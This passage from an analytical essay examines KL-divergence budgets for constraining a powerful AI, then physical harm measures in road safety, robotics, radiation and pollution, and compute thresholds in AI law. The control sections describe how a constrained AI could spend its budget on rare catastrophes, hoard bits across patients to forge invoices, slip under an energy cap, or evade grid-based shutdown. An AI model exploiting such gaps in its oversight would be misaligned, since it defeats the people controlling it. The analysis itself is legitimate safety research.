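Here $Q(x)$ is the chance that the harmless model would produce output $x$, $P(x)$ is the chance that the blend produces it, and $\kappa$ is the budget in bits. If the harmless model gives each of the two drugs a 50% chance, the powerful AI can choose between them using $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. The rest of the sentence uses none of the budget, because the harmless model would have written it anyway. If the harmless model had given the chosen drug a 10% chance and the other 90%, the choice would use $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.3$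 bits.

This limit doesn't require an accounting boundary. The AI affects the future only through its output, so by the data processing inequality, if the distribution of its outputs stays within $\kappa$ bits of the harmless model's, so does the distribution of everything that follows, including the traders' decisions, the evacuations and the fires. A cap on the agent's own energy use doesn't limit later effects in this way.

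The limit can also distinguish the two invoices. Suppose the harmless model has the supplier's details and copies each digit of the account number correctly with a probability of 99.9%. Each wrong digit then uses about 13 bits, and a thief's number that differs in all eight digits uses 105 bits. Because the limit applies to the average number of bits used, a limit of one bit would allow that forgery about 1% of the time, and a limit of 50 bits would allow it nearly half the time. If the harmless model doesn't know the account number, every digit uses 3.3 bits, and the genuine number uses as many bits as the thief's.

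One commenter on the post worried about rare disasters. Even if the harmless model had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, the penalty for doing so would be about 40 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a trillion. Over a 400-word answer, that is a tenth of a bit per word.

The post reaches the same conclusion about its own guarantee. If the harmless model has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the blend's probability $q$ can be as high as the limit allows:

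$$q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \kappa$$

If $p$ is one in a million and the budget is one bit, $q$ can reach 7%. Making the harmless model a million times safer, so that $p$ is one in a trillion, only lowers this maximum to 3%.

The guarantee is weak because KL divergence is an average. An AI can behave like the harmless model most of the time and use its whole KL limit on an occasional disaster. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% of actions limits each outcome separately, because it can't make any outcome more than 100 times as likely as it is under the harmless model. Its KL divergence from that model is 6.6 bits. The table compares the two kinds of limit at the same number of bits.

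| Budget | KL limit, $p$ = one in a million | KL limit, $p$ = one in a trillion | Limit on every outcome, $p$ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 7% | 3% | 2 in a million |
| 6.6 bits | 38% | 18% | 100 in a million |
| 20 bits | 100% | 53% | 100% |

A designer who wants to use bits should therefore probably limit the bits for every outcome rather than the average. The drawback is that the AI can then only rarely give an answer that the harmless model would almost never give. If the right treatment for a patient is one the harmless model would suggest once in a million times, a 6.6-bit limit on every outcome would let the powerful AI suggest it at most once in 10,000.

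A KL limit also restricts useful departures from the harmless model. In a small experiment in the post, one model learned to predict the next item in a sequence and another learned to earn a reward between 0 and 5 on it. With the predictor as the harmless model, the best reward under the limit levelled off well below the maximum, because the predictor gave high probability to the wrong answers. An untrained model worked better as the harmless model when the limit was loose, because it did not strongly favor any answer.

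The commenter who worried about stabbing suggested restricting the powerful AI to the most likely 98% of the harmless model's actions, hoping to rule out anything with less than a 1% chance. But the rule can still allow such actions. If the harmless model has 100 equally likely replies and one is deadly, the rule removes only two replies and probably still allows the deadly one. The rule also fails on the forged invoice when the harmless model can't predict the account number, because all ten digits are then equally likely and the rule allows them all.

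Budgets also add up over time. One bit per patient is a small allowance, but an AI that could save up the bits from 1,000 patients for one message would have enough to forge nine invoices at 105 bits each. A designer can prevent this by making the allowance expire after each patient. The post also discusses an overall budget, under which the system should fail gracefully when the bits run out, by carrying on as the harmless model would.

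All of this depends on having a harmless model. The forgery takes 105 bits only because that model has learned to copy a supplier's account number rather than invent one. A model trained on a fraudster's outbox would put the thief's number on the invoice by itself, and it would take 105 bits to get the supplier's real number there instead.

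## Whether energy and mass predict harm in other fields

Road engineers, robot makers, radiation physicists and environmental accountants have tried to measure harm in joules or kilograms. Most of them could test the measure against a long record of injuries, which designers of AI agents lack.

### Injury as a transfer of energy

In 1942 the American engineer Hugh De Haven published a study of people who had survived falls of 15 to 45 metres. *Injuries are not accidents*, an article on the history of injury prevention, credits him with turning attention to how energy is exchanged in a collision and under what conditions. The conditions matter a great deal. A 70-kilogram person who falls 30 metres lands with 20,600 joules of kinetic energy. If hard ground stops the body within five centimetres, the average deceleration is 600 times the acceleration of gravity. A stunt performer's air bag stops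 the body over three metres, which reduces the average to ten times gravity, and the performer avoids serious injury.

In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson argued that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing, so researchers should classify the causes of injury by the form of energy involved. William Haddon, a physician who later ran the first US federal road safety agency, built a theory of prevention on this idea. In a road crash, a car carries kinetic energy to the victim, much as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite. *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response* describes his chart, which has four columns and a row each for before, during and after the event. One column covers energy and its carrier, and the others cover the person at risk, the physical surroundings, and the laws and customs of the place.

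Haddon saw that energy transfer doesn't explain every injury, since a person who drowns receives hardly any energy from the water. He therefore added a second class of injuries, in which something interferes with the body's normal exchange of energy. *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control*, a review of mapping methods in the field, also defines injury to include both classes. An injury results either from acute exposure to mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical or radiant energy, or from too little of something vital such as oxygen, in each case beyond what the body can tolerate.

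Haddon later listed ten ways to prevent injury. Only the first two, never gathering the energy and gathering less of it, are like an energy cap. The others include releasing the energy more slowly, using distance or a barrier to protect whatever it might hit, and making the target stronger.

### How speed predicts pedestrian deaths

Collisions between cars and pedestrians are a favourable test for the energy theory, because the mechanism is always much the same and police record the deaths. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, combined 20 studies from six countries. Fifteen of these covered deaths, with 36,138 pedestrians between them. Each extra kilometre per hour raised the odds of death by about 11%, and the risk reached 50% at 59 km/h. These figures correspond to the curve

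$$P(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.102\,(v - 59)}}$$

where $v$ is the impact speed in km/h.

To turn speed into energy, suppose a car of mass $M$ hits a pedestrian of mass $m$ and the two move off together. The energy that goes into denting the car and injuring the person is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{mM}{m+M}$$

with $v$ in metres per second. For a 1,500-kilogram car and a 70-kilogram pedestrian, $\mu$ is 67 kilograms.

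| Impact speed | Car's kinetic energy | Energy lost in the collision | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 52 kJ | 2.3 kJ | 5% |
| 37 km/h | 79 kJ | 3.5 kJ | 10% |
| 50 km/h | 145 kJ | 6.5 kJ | 29% |
| 59 km/h | 201 kJ | 9.0 kJ | 50% |
| 80 km/h | 370 kJ | 16.5 kJ | 90% |

In pedestrian collisions, energy tracks harm well if the researcher counts the energy lost in the collision rather than the vehicle's total kinetic energy. A 40-tonne lorry at 50 km/h has 27 times the kinetic energy of a 1.5-tonne car at the same speed, but it loses only about 5% more in the collision, because the pedestrian's small mass limits the loss. The lorry may still be deadlier because its front has a different shape, and the energy lost doesn't measure that difference.

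The curve also applies only to pedestrians hit by the fronts of vehicles. A collision at 35 km/h dissipates about as much energy as a rifle bullet with 3.2 kilojoules carries, and the formula predicts that about 8% of pedestrians hit at that speed die. The bullet is far more dangerous because it delivers its energy to a narrow channel through the body.

Even for this one mechanism, researchers' estimates have differed widely. Hussain and colleagues report that early studies put the risk of death at 60 km/h at 80 to 90%, while a later review put it at about 20%. The reviewers attributed the difference to samples that included too many fatal crashes. For example, if 10% of crashes nationally are fatal but 3 of the 20 crashes in a sample are, researchers will estimate a 15% risk unless they correct for the difference. Hussain and colleagues found that this correction made little difference to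 their own estimate of how steeply risk rises with speed, though they also found signs of publication bias.

The risk of death at a given speed can also change as cars and hospitals change. The formula above gives a 42% risk at 56 km/h, but according to IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, the most recent analysis of German crashes gives 10%. The risk can therefore differ fourfold at the same collision energy, and engineers have to keep fitting the curve to new crash records.

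The curve also applies only when a car has hit somebody. A car doing 110 km/h on an empty motorway has 700 kilojoules of kinetic energy, nearly twice as much as in the last row of the table, but endangers no pedestrians.

### Contact limits for robots

Some factory robots work beside people without a fence, so engineers have had to decide how hard a robot may touch someone. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, sets limits for 29 points on the body. It has separate limits for force and pressure, and for slow clamping and brief impact.

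It also converts force into energy by treating each part of the body as a spring. If the force limit is $F$ and the stiffness is $k$, the most energy the robot may transfer is

$$E = \frac{F^2}{2k}$$

Setting this equal to $\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, with $\mu$ defined as for a road crash, gives the robot's highest safe speed, $v = F/\sqrt{\mu k}$. The table gives this speed for a robot whose moving parts have an effective mass of 10 kilograms.

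| Part of the body | Force limit in an impact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Energy limit | Robot's highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 25,000 N/m | 40 kg | 1.6 J | 0.63 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.6 kg | 0.5 J | 1.4 m/s |

The hand can take only a third as much energy as the chest, but the robot may move more than twice as fast near the hand, because a free hand is light and gets pushed aside. If the robot traps the hand against a table, the force limit halves because the hand can't move away.

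This energy cap works, and it is very different from the caps that AI researchers have discussed. It counts only the energy that crosses a patch of the person's skin, so the robot's motors and computer may use millions of joules during a shift without breaking it. The limit for the chest is 1.6 joules, about what a one-kilogram vase gains in falling 16 centimetres.

Energy and force still don't cover every kind of contact. If the robot holds a needle with a 0.1-square-millimetre tip and presses it against someone's breastbone with five newtons, the force is a small fraction of the limit, but the pressure is 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, about 40 times the limit for that spot. The specification therefore needs limits on both force and pressure. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute for factory automation, summarised the practice as force limits for blunt contacts and pressure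 limits for semi-sharp ones. Impacts to the head and neck were not allowed, whatever their energy.

The limits come from tests of when pressure starts to hurt. *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, describes a project that ended in October 2014. DGUV explains elsewhere that researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people at the 29 points, three times at each point. They held the body part still and pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges into it, steadily raising the load until the person first felt pain. The results went into ISO/TS 15066. Before that, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, engineers had relied on published studies and scattered laboratory tests.

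The Mainz data don't cover everything in the specification. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls most of the specification's limits preliminary, because they rest on a literature survey that nobody had checked. Fraunhofer researchers then tested more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a plunger for clamping, and DGUV presents the resulting limits as promising replacements. They used probes of several shapes because earlier research had found that the pain threshold depends on the size and shape of the contact area. They also hypothesized that people tolerate more when the contact is shorter (DGUV, 2019).

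The requirements for these robots are now in ISO 10218-2, a 2025 standard. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*, which advertises a testing service, still cites ISO/TS 15066 as the source of its limit values.

The standards committee chose pain as the criterion, and no measurement determined that choice. It could have chosen bruises or fractures, which would have allowed faster robots but been much harder to test on volunteers. Once it had chosen pain, experiments determined the limits in newtons and joules.

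### Grays and sieverts

Radiation is the best-known case in which a small amount of energy does great harm. Physicists measure the absorbed dose in grays, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. Without medical care, a dose of about 4 grays to the whole body kills roughly half the people who receive it within two months. Body tissue takes about 3,500 joules to warm one kilogram by one degree, so the dose raises the body's temperature by

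$$\frac{4}{3{,}500} \approx 0.001\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

A fatal dose of radiation gives a 70-kilogram person 280 joules, about a third of the energy used by a median Gemini prompt. A three-gram sip of tea at 60 °C gives the body as much heat. A pleasant hot bath that warms the same person by half a degree delivers 122,500 joules, over 400 times as much as the radiation.

The harm differs because heat spreads over every molecule in the body and moves each one very slightly faster, while ionizing radiation puts a large amount of energy into single molecules. That is enough to knock electrons loose and break strands of DNA. A dose of one gray causes roughly 40 breaks through both strands in each cell. After 4 grays, many cells in the bone marrow can no longer divide, and the body runs short of the blood cells that fight infection and stop bleeding.

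For smaller doses the main worry is cancer, and there the gray isn't enough even among types of radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, therefore applies two sets of weights. The first gives the equivalent dose to a tissue $T$:

$$H_T = \sum_R w_R\, D_{T,R}$$

where $D_{T,R}$ is the absorbed dose from radiation of type $R$. The weight $w_R$ is 1 for gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles, which deposit their energy in a short, dense track. The second set adds up the tissues into an effective dose:

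$$E = \sum_T w_T\, H_T$$

The tissue weight $w_T$ is 0.12 for the lungs and 0.01 for the skin, and the weights for all tissues add up to 1. Both results are in sieverts.

Suppose the skin absorbs one milligray of gamma rays. The effective dose is 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 millisieverts. If the lungs instead absorb one milligray of alpha particles, perhaps from breathing radon, the effective dose is 1 × 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 millisieverts. Both tissues absorb the same energy per kilogram, but the second effective dose is 240 times as large.

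Both sets of weights come from measurements of harm, not from physics. Biologists estimate the first set by exposing cells and animals to different types of radiation and comparing the doses that produce the same damage. The second set comes largely from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 1950 researchers have followed about 120,000 people in those cities and compared the survivors' cancers with the doses they received.

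The Commission changes the weights when the evidence changes. Between its 1990 and 2007 recommendations, it cut the weight for the ovaries and testes from 0.20 to 0.08 and raised the weight for the breast from 0.05 to 0.12. The same dose of gamma rays to the breast that had counted as 0.05 millisieverts now counts as 0.12.

The weights are also valid only for the kind of harm they were derived from. The effective dose estimates the long-term risk from low doses, averaged over ages and sexes. Doctors treating someone who has just received 4 grays don't use it, because the danger then is bone marrow failure, for which the cancer weights are wrong. When the target is a tumour, a higher dose to it is better, and cancer specialists may give it 60 grays in daily doses of 2 grays.

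### Exergy as a measure of pollution

An engineer rating pollution in joules would probably start with exergy, which is free energy measured relative to the surroundings, so a substance in equilibrium with them has no exergy.

Proponents of exergy as a measure of pollution argue that something in balance with its surroundings can't change them. *The Tenuous Use of Exergy as a Measure of Resource Value or Waste Impact* (Gaudreau, Fraser and Murphy, 2009) quotes proponents as calling the exergy of an emission "a measure of the potential of the emission to change or impact the environment".

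Chemical exergy, a measure of the work stored in a substance, can be a very poor guide to harm. In standard tables, a kilogram of table sugar has about 17 million joules, mostly because it burns, and a kilogram of mercury has a little over half a million. Tipping sugar into a lake therefore scores around thirty times as high as tipping in the same weight of mercury, which is far more toxic. Carbon dioxide has even less exergy per kilogram than mercury, because its carbon has already burned. Its exergy doesn't reflect the damage it does by trapping heat, because that energy comes from sunlight and isn't stored in the gas.

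Gaudreau, Fraser and Murphy raise deeper problems with the definition. Calculating exergy requires a reference environment, an infinite system in stable equilibrium where no further chemical reactions can happen. The Earth isn't in such an equilibrium, since the oxygen in its air would react with the wood on its land if somebody lit it. Every substance in the waste must also be present in the reference environment, because otherwise even a trace of it would have infinite exergy. Analysts get around this by calculating the work in steps, converting a missing substance into ones the environment contains, but the result then depends on which environment they assume.

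The critics also complain that nobody has validated the link between exergy and the value of a resource. Proponents apply correction factors for how far real mining and refining exceed the theoretical minimum. For concentrating a metal from the Earth's crust, the paper lists factors of 97 for iron, 343 for copper and 422,879 for gold. Because these factors vary by thousands of times, most of the information in the corrected figures comes from them.

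*Exergy analysis and resource accounting*, Gaudreau's master's thesis from the same year, adds that proponents treat exergy sometimes as helpful and sometimes as harmful. Petrol has the same exergy in a fuel tank as in a river, so its exergy doesn't show whether it is a resource or a pollutant. That depends on where the petrol is and who needs the river.

The same three critics still see a use for exergy. Their later paper, *The Characteristics of the Exergy Reference Environment and Its Implications* (2012), suggests returning to reference states chosen for a single process when the aim is to make that process more efficient. Exergy works well for a power station engineer who wants to know where the plant wastes fuel, because the machine and its surroundings are known.

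### Tonnes as a measure of environmental damage

Environmental accountants have also tried using weight alone to measure environmental damage. Many governments publish how many tonnes of material their economies extract and import, minus exports. The reasoning is that everything an economy takes in must eventually come out as waste or emissions, so fewer tonnes should mean less damage. In the early 2000s the Dutch government and the European Commission asked researchers whether this was true.

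*Economy-wide material flows and environmental policy* (de Bruyn, Sevenster and colleagues, 2004), a report for the Dutch government, compared the weight of 34 materials that the Netherlands consumed in 2000 with their environmental impact. It took the impact per kilogram from life cycle assessments, which add up the damage from mining or growing a material to throwing it away. Weight explained less than 3% of the variation in impact. At the extremes, sand weighed a great deal and did little damage, while animal fats weighed little and did a great deal.

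Van der Voet, van Oers and Nikolic (2004), in *Dematerialization*, found that the impact of a kilogram of material varies by many orders of magnitude, and that materials people use in bulk generally do less harm per kilogram than those they use in small amounts. The materials that did the most harm overall were either scarce and very harmful per kilogram, such as heavy metals, or plentiful and moderately harmful, such as farm products and plastics.

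*Policy Review on Decoupling* (van der Voet, van Oers and colleagues, 2005), written for the Commission, extended the comparison to 28 European countries. Weight explained 0.3% of the variation in impact across individual materials, but tonnes per person explained 56% of the variation in impact per person across countries. The table gives the study's correlations between weight and impact within each class of material, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

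| Class of material | Correlation of weight with impact |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.96 |
| Building materials | 0.88 |
| Crops, wood and other biomass | 0.73 |
| Metals | 0.36 |
| Industrial minerals | −0.04 |
| All materials together | 0.73 |

Weight predicts harm best for fossil fuels, because burning them causes most of the damage. People burn nearly all of the fuel, and each tonne gives off a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide and smoke. Weight predicts harm poorly for metals, a class that groups iron with lead and nickel. Van der Voet and colleagues warn that the match for fuels may partly reflect how they defined the two totals.

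The results across countries also look better than they are for other reasons. The impact score is each material's weight multiplied by a factor for that material, so weight is on both sides of the comparison. The researchers also had to combine 13 kinds of damage, from global warming to human toxicity, into one score. They counted each kind equally, which they described as an illustration, not a political choice. They left out some scarce materials with very high impacts per kilogram because they lacked data.

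They attribute the match to European economies using materials in similar proportions. If every country's mix is about the same, a country that uses twice the tonnes does about twice the damage, even if some materials do more harm per tonne than others. Researchers at Leiden University later compared five kinds of indicator, including tonnes, impact-weighted tonnes and the land a country's consumption takes up. They concluded that none was ideal for tracking whether damage was growing more slowly than the economy, and that each had its own uses.

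The strongest evidence that energy and mass do predict harm comes from products. Steinmann and colleagues compared 976 products in *Resource Footprints Are Good Proxies of Environmental Damage* (2017) and found that their use of energy, materials, land and water together accounted for more than 90% of the variation in damage to human health and biodiversity. Energy use was the main predictor of damage to health, because most of the energy came from burning fossil fuels. These measures therefore offer a simple way to compare products, but the link between energy and health damage depends on pollution from those fuels. It would weaken for a factory that switched to solar power, even if its energy use stayed the same.

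### Weights that carry over

Physical measures predicted harm well in these fields when one known mechanism acted on a known kind of target, as when a car hits a pedestrian or a robot presses on a hand. In other cases people had to weight the measures, and they based the weights on observed harm. Some of these weights are much more useful than others, which matters for AI.

The factor of 20 for alpha particles is useful because it also applies to new exposures. With fifteen tissue weights and a few more for types of radiation, an inspector can rate an exposure that nobody has had before. Researchers had to study survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to get those weights, but anyone can now use them without counting cancers again.

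A weight for the energy in a forged invoice doesn't carry over from one company to another, because the same forgery can cost one company $50,000 and a more careful one nothing. The weight for the first company would also fall to zero if it became as careful. People who have lost money to a fraud learn to look out for it, whereas human tissue reacts to alpha particles much as it did in 1950.

A measure can also lose its value when people set targets with it. Van der Voet and colleagues thought tonnes could serve as a headline figure for up to about ten years, while an economy's mix of materials stayed roughly the same, but not once a government was actively trying to reduce environmental damage. A ministry with a target in tonnes could meet it most easily by using less sand, which would do the environment very little good, so the policy itself would break the link between weight and damage.

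The crash statistics have the same weakness. A pedestrian hit at 30 km/h has a 5% risk of death, but that figure is an average over accidents, in which most drivers were trying to stop. An AI agent that gained by killing someone would not be trying to avoid harm, and could stay within an energy cap by pushing them down a staircase.

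## Computing power and electricity as legal measures of AI risk

Road engineers could fit their risk curve to crash records. Lawmakers have no comparable record for AI, but several have adopted a physical measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. They apply it to the model as a whole, not to anything the model does.

### The European threshold

The computing power used to train a model is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. If training one takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, the European Commission presumes that it has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.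 The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the annex lists criteria that include the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the size of the data set and the computation used for training. The Commission may measure that computation in operations or infer it from other variables, such as the estimated cost, time or energy consumption of training. Electricity use can therefore serve as a proxy for computation, which is itself a proxy for risk. Other criteria relate more closely to what a model does. According to Commission guidance, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

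In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains how a developer should count. One method uses the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is how many seconds they run, $H$ is each chip's peak speed and $U$ is the fraction of that speed they achieve. For many language models, the developer can instead use $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches $10^{25}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.

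The total includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and the generation of any private synthetic data. It leaves out failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Under this last exemption, a company could spend $10^{26}$ operations on a parent and $10^{24}$ on a smaller model that imitates it, and the smaller model would fall well below the threshold.

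### The American thresholds

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was $10^{23}$. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the federal government has had no general threshold of this kind since.

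State laws have adopted the higher threshold. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, that the count includes fine-tuning, and that both states define a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require outside safety audits of such models.

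| Rule | Training threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | in force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $10^{26}$ | takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ | revoked in January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | $10^{26}$ | not enacted |

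The House bill would originally have stopped states from adding new duties in areas such as incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors announced a revision in November that would let stronger state laws stand.

### How much electricity is $10^{25}$ operations?

The energy needed for a training run depends on the chips. If each chip and its share of the server draw $P$ watts, and the building needs $k$ times as much electricity as the servers, the total is

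$$E = \frac{C\,P\,k}{H\,U}$$

The Commission's own example uses the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, with a peak speed of $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and 50% utilisation. Suppose that each chip accounts for 800 watts, and that cooling and other losses add 20%. Then

$$E = \frac{10^{25} \times 800 \times 1.2}{3 \times 10^{14} \times 0.5} = 6.4 \times 10^{13}\ \text{J}$$

or 17.8 million kilowatt-hours. This is about the energy of the 15-kiloton bomb in the earlier table, and a smelter that makes a tonne of aluminium an hour uses as much in 53 days. If the training took 90 days, it would need about 8,600 chips and draw 8.2 megawatts.

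The H100, the A100's successor, has a peak speed of about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At 1,275 watts per chip, with the same utilisation and losses, the run would use $3.1 \times 10^{13}$ joules, or 8.6 million kilowatt-hours.

Ten million kilowatt-hours would power about $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations on the older chips and $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ on the newer ones, so an inspector who has only an electricity bill can't tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Knowing the type of chip removes most of the ambiguity, which is probably why Annex XIII lists energy as one variable to combine with others.

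The difference between chips is also a good reason to set the legal limit in operations rather than energy. If the EU had set its limit at 17.8 million kilowatt-hours, a developer who bought H100s could have done twice as much training without reaching it. Counting operations corrects for better chips but not for better training methods.

### The case for counting operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute (the total number of operations) is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It tends to rise with a model's capability, and a developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins. A company that rents out computers can also check it without seeing the model or its data.

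They also think the measure is hard to cheat. A developer could tune a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting the computation while keeping the same method makes the model worse. Finally, larger runs cost more. They estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a run of $10^{25}$ operations and about $70 million for $10^{26}$, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

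Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because it is connected to risk through three links. More computation lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with more capability, and more capability tends to go with more risk. If each link is linear and the errors are independent, the correlation between computation and risk is the product of the three links' correlations. Three correlations of 0.9 would give 0.73. If the last were only 0.5, the result would be 0.41, and computation would explain about 16% of the variation in risk. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk.

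For this reason they want the threshold to be only a first filter. A model above it would undergo capability tests, and the results would determine most of the safeguards. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise gives ease of use as the main reason lawmakers rely on the measure despite fair criticism.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, thinks a compute threshold is a poor choice even as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to the limited purpose of thresholds. They accepted that the relationship could weaken, but expected this to be gradual.

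The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, feared that its fixed threshold would eventually cover routine models while missing efficient smaller ones.

The two positions make different predictions, and models released since then provide a partial test.

**Smaller training runs.** DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives

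$$6 \times 3.7 \times 10^{10} \times 1.48 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, a third of the European threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ for the original GPT-4, which did worse on standard tests. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best available in January 2025, using only about 5% more chip time.

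The computation needed for roughly GPT-4's level of ability fell more than sixfold in 21 months, which fits an earlier Epoch estimate that it halves about every eight months. Heim and Koessler were right that there would be no sudden break, but this fall is fast compared with the time it takes to change a law.

Developers can also train a new model with less computation than their previous one. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) makes this point about the leading companies in general, and Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Both models probably took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, so the European filter would still cover them. A threshold of $10^{26}$ is more likely to miss such a model, because a company's new model could be better than the last one it had to report and still fall below the threshold.

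**Training after the first run.** Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first large training run, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more computation. This advice looked dated by July 2025, when xAI's presentation of Grok 4 showed about as much computation going into reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, as into the first run. The European and state rules count both, which now seems the better choice.

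None of these thresholds counts the computation that a model uses when it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways of making a model more capable at this stage, such as having it reason at length or produce many answers and keep the best. For example, if a model finds a working break-in on 5% of tries and can check whether it succeeded, 50 independent tries give it a $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, chance of at least one success. The computation used to train it stays the same however many tries it makes, and whether its developer runs one copy or 1,200, the number of agents in the Hugging Face test.

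Running a model also takes a lot of computation. A service that answers a billion prompts a day, at 864 joules each, uses as much electricity in 36 days as the H100 training run in the example above.

If the computing needed to train a given ability has kept halving every eight months, an ability that took $10^{25}$ operations when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 took about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ two years later. The largest training runs have also kept growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed $10^{26}$. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, many of them no longer among the most capable, and still misses newer models with the abilities that worried lawmakers.

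Hooker's criticism seems right about any particular threshold, and Heim and Koessler seem right that a threshold is useful for finding the leading companies. The preamble to the EU's Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for changing the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it, so a model like R1 could still be covered. But designation depends on someone at the Commission already suspecting the model, and the threshold was meant to save the work of identifying such models.

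### Electricity as a lever

A 2026 proposal would use the electricity supply to help govern AI. An operator applying to connect a very large data centre to the grid would have to disclose who owns the site, who its main customers are, and whether it will train or run the most advanced models. Auditors would check the answers. Sites that complied could get faster or more reliable connections, and the government could cut a site's power in an emergency. An AI safety agency, rather than the grid companies, would judge whether a model is safe.

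Some rules on large electricity users already exist for reasons other than AI risk. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electricity company, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners and can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice. The EU requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use each year.

Unlike a cap on the energy an agent may use, the proposal applies to a building and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Its author also thinks it could slow an AI trying to escape human control, since the AI would have to secure generators, fuel and staff as well as software.

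The author lists serious limits to these controls. A company can avoid them by building its own gas turbines, moving abroad or spreading its work over several sites. Cutting the power could also shut down hospital or banking systems in the same building, and a government could abuse the disclosures to watch or censor people. The controls are weakest where AI with dangerous abilities is cheap and can run on a few ordinary machines.

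The worked example also suggests that the proposal could miss a run of $10^{25}$ operations. The proposal is aimed at sites that draw hundreds of megawatts, but such a run takes only 8.2 megawatts for 90 days on the older chips, or about two megawatts if the developer is willing to wait a year. Cutting the power stops every computation in the building, but it doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email.

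### Who has to report, and what counts as harm

California's law uses the number of computing operations to decide which developers have duties, but it defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Nobody could work out the casualties or the damage from the number of operations. The bill's text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future.

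The training total is also fixed before the model does anything, so a model above the threshold stays above it whether it warns a town about a flood, sends a genuine invoice or sends one with a thief's account number. The total does indicate how much the developer could spend and, roughly, how capable the model is likely to be, which helps a regulator with few inspectors choose which companies to visit.

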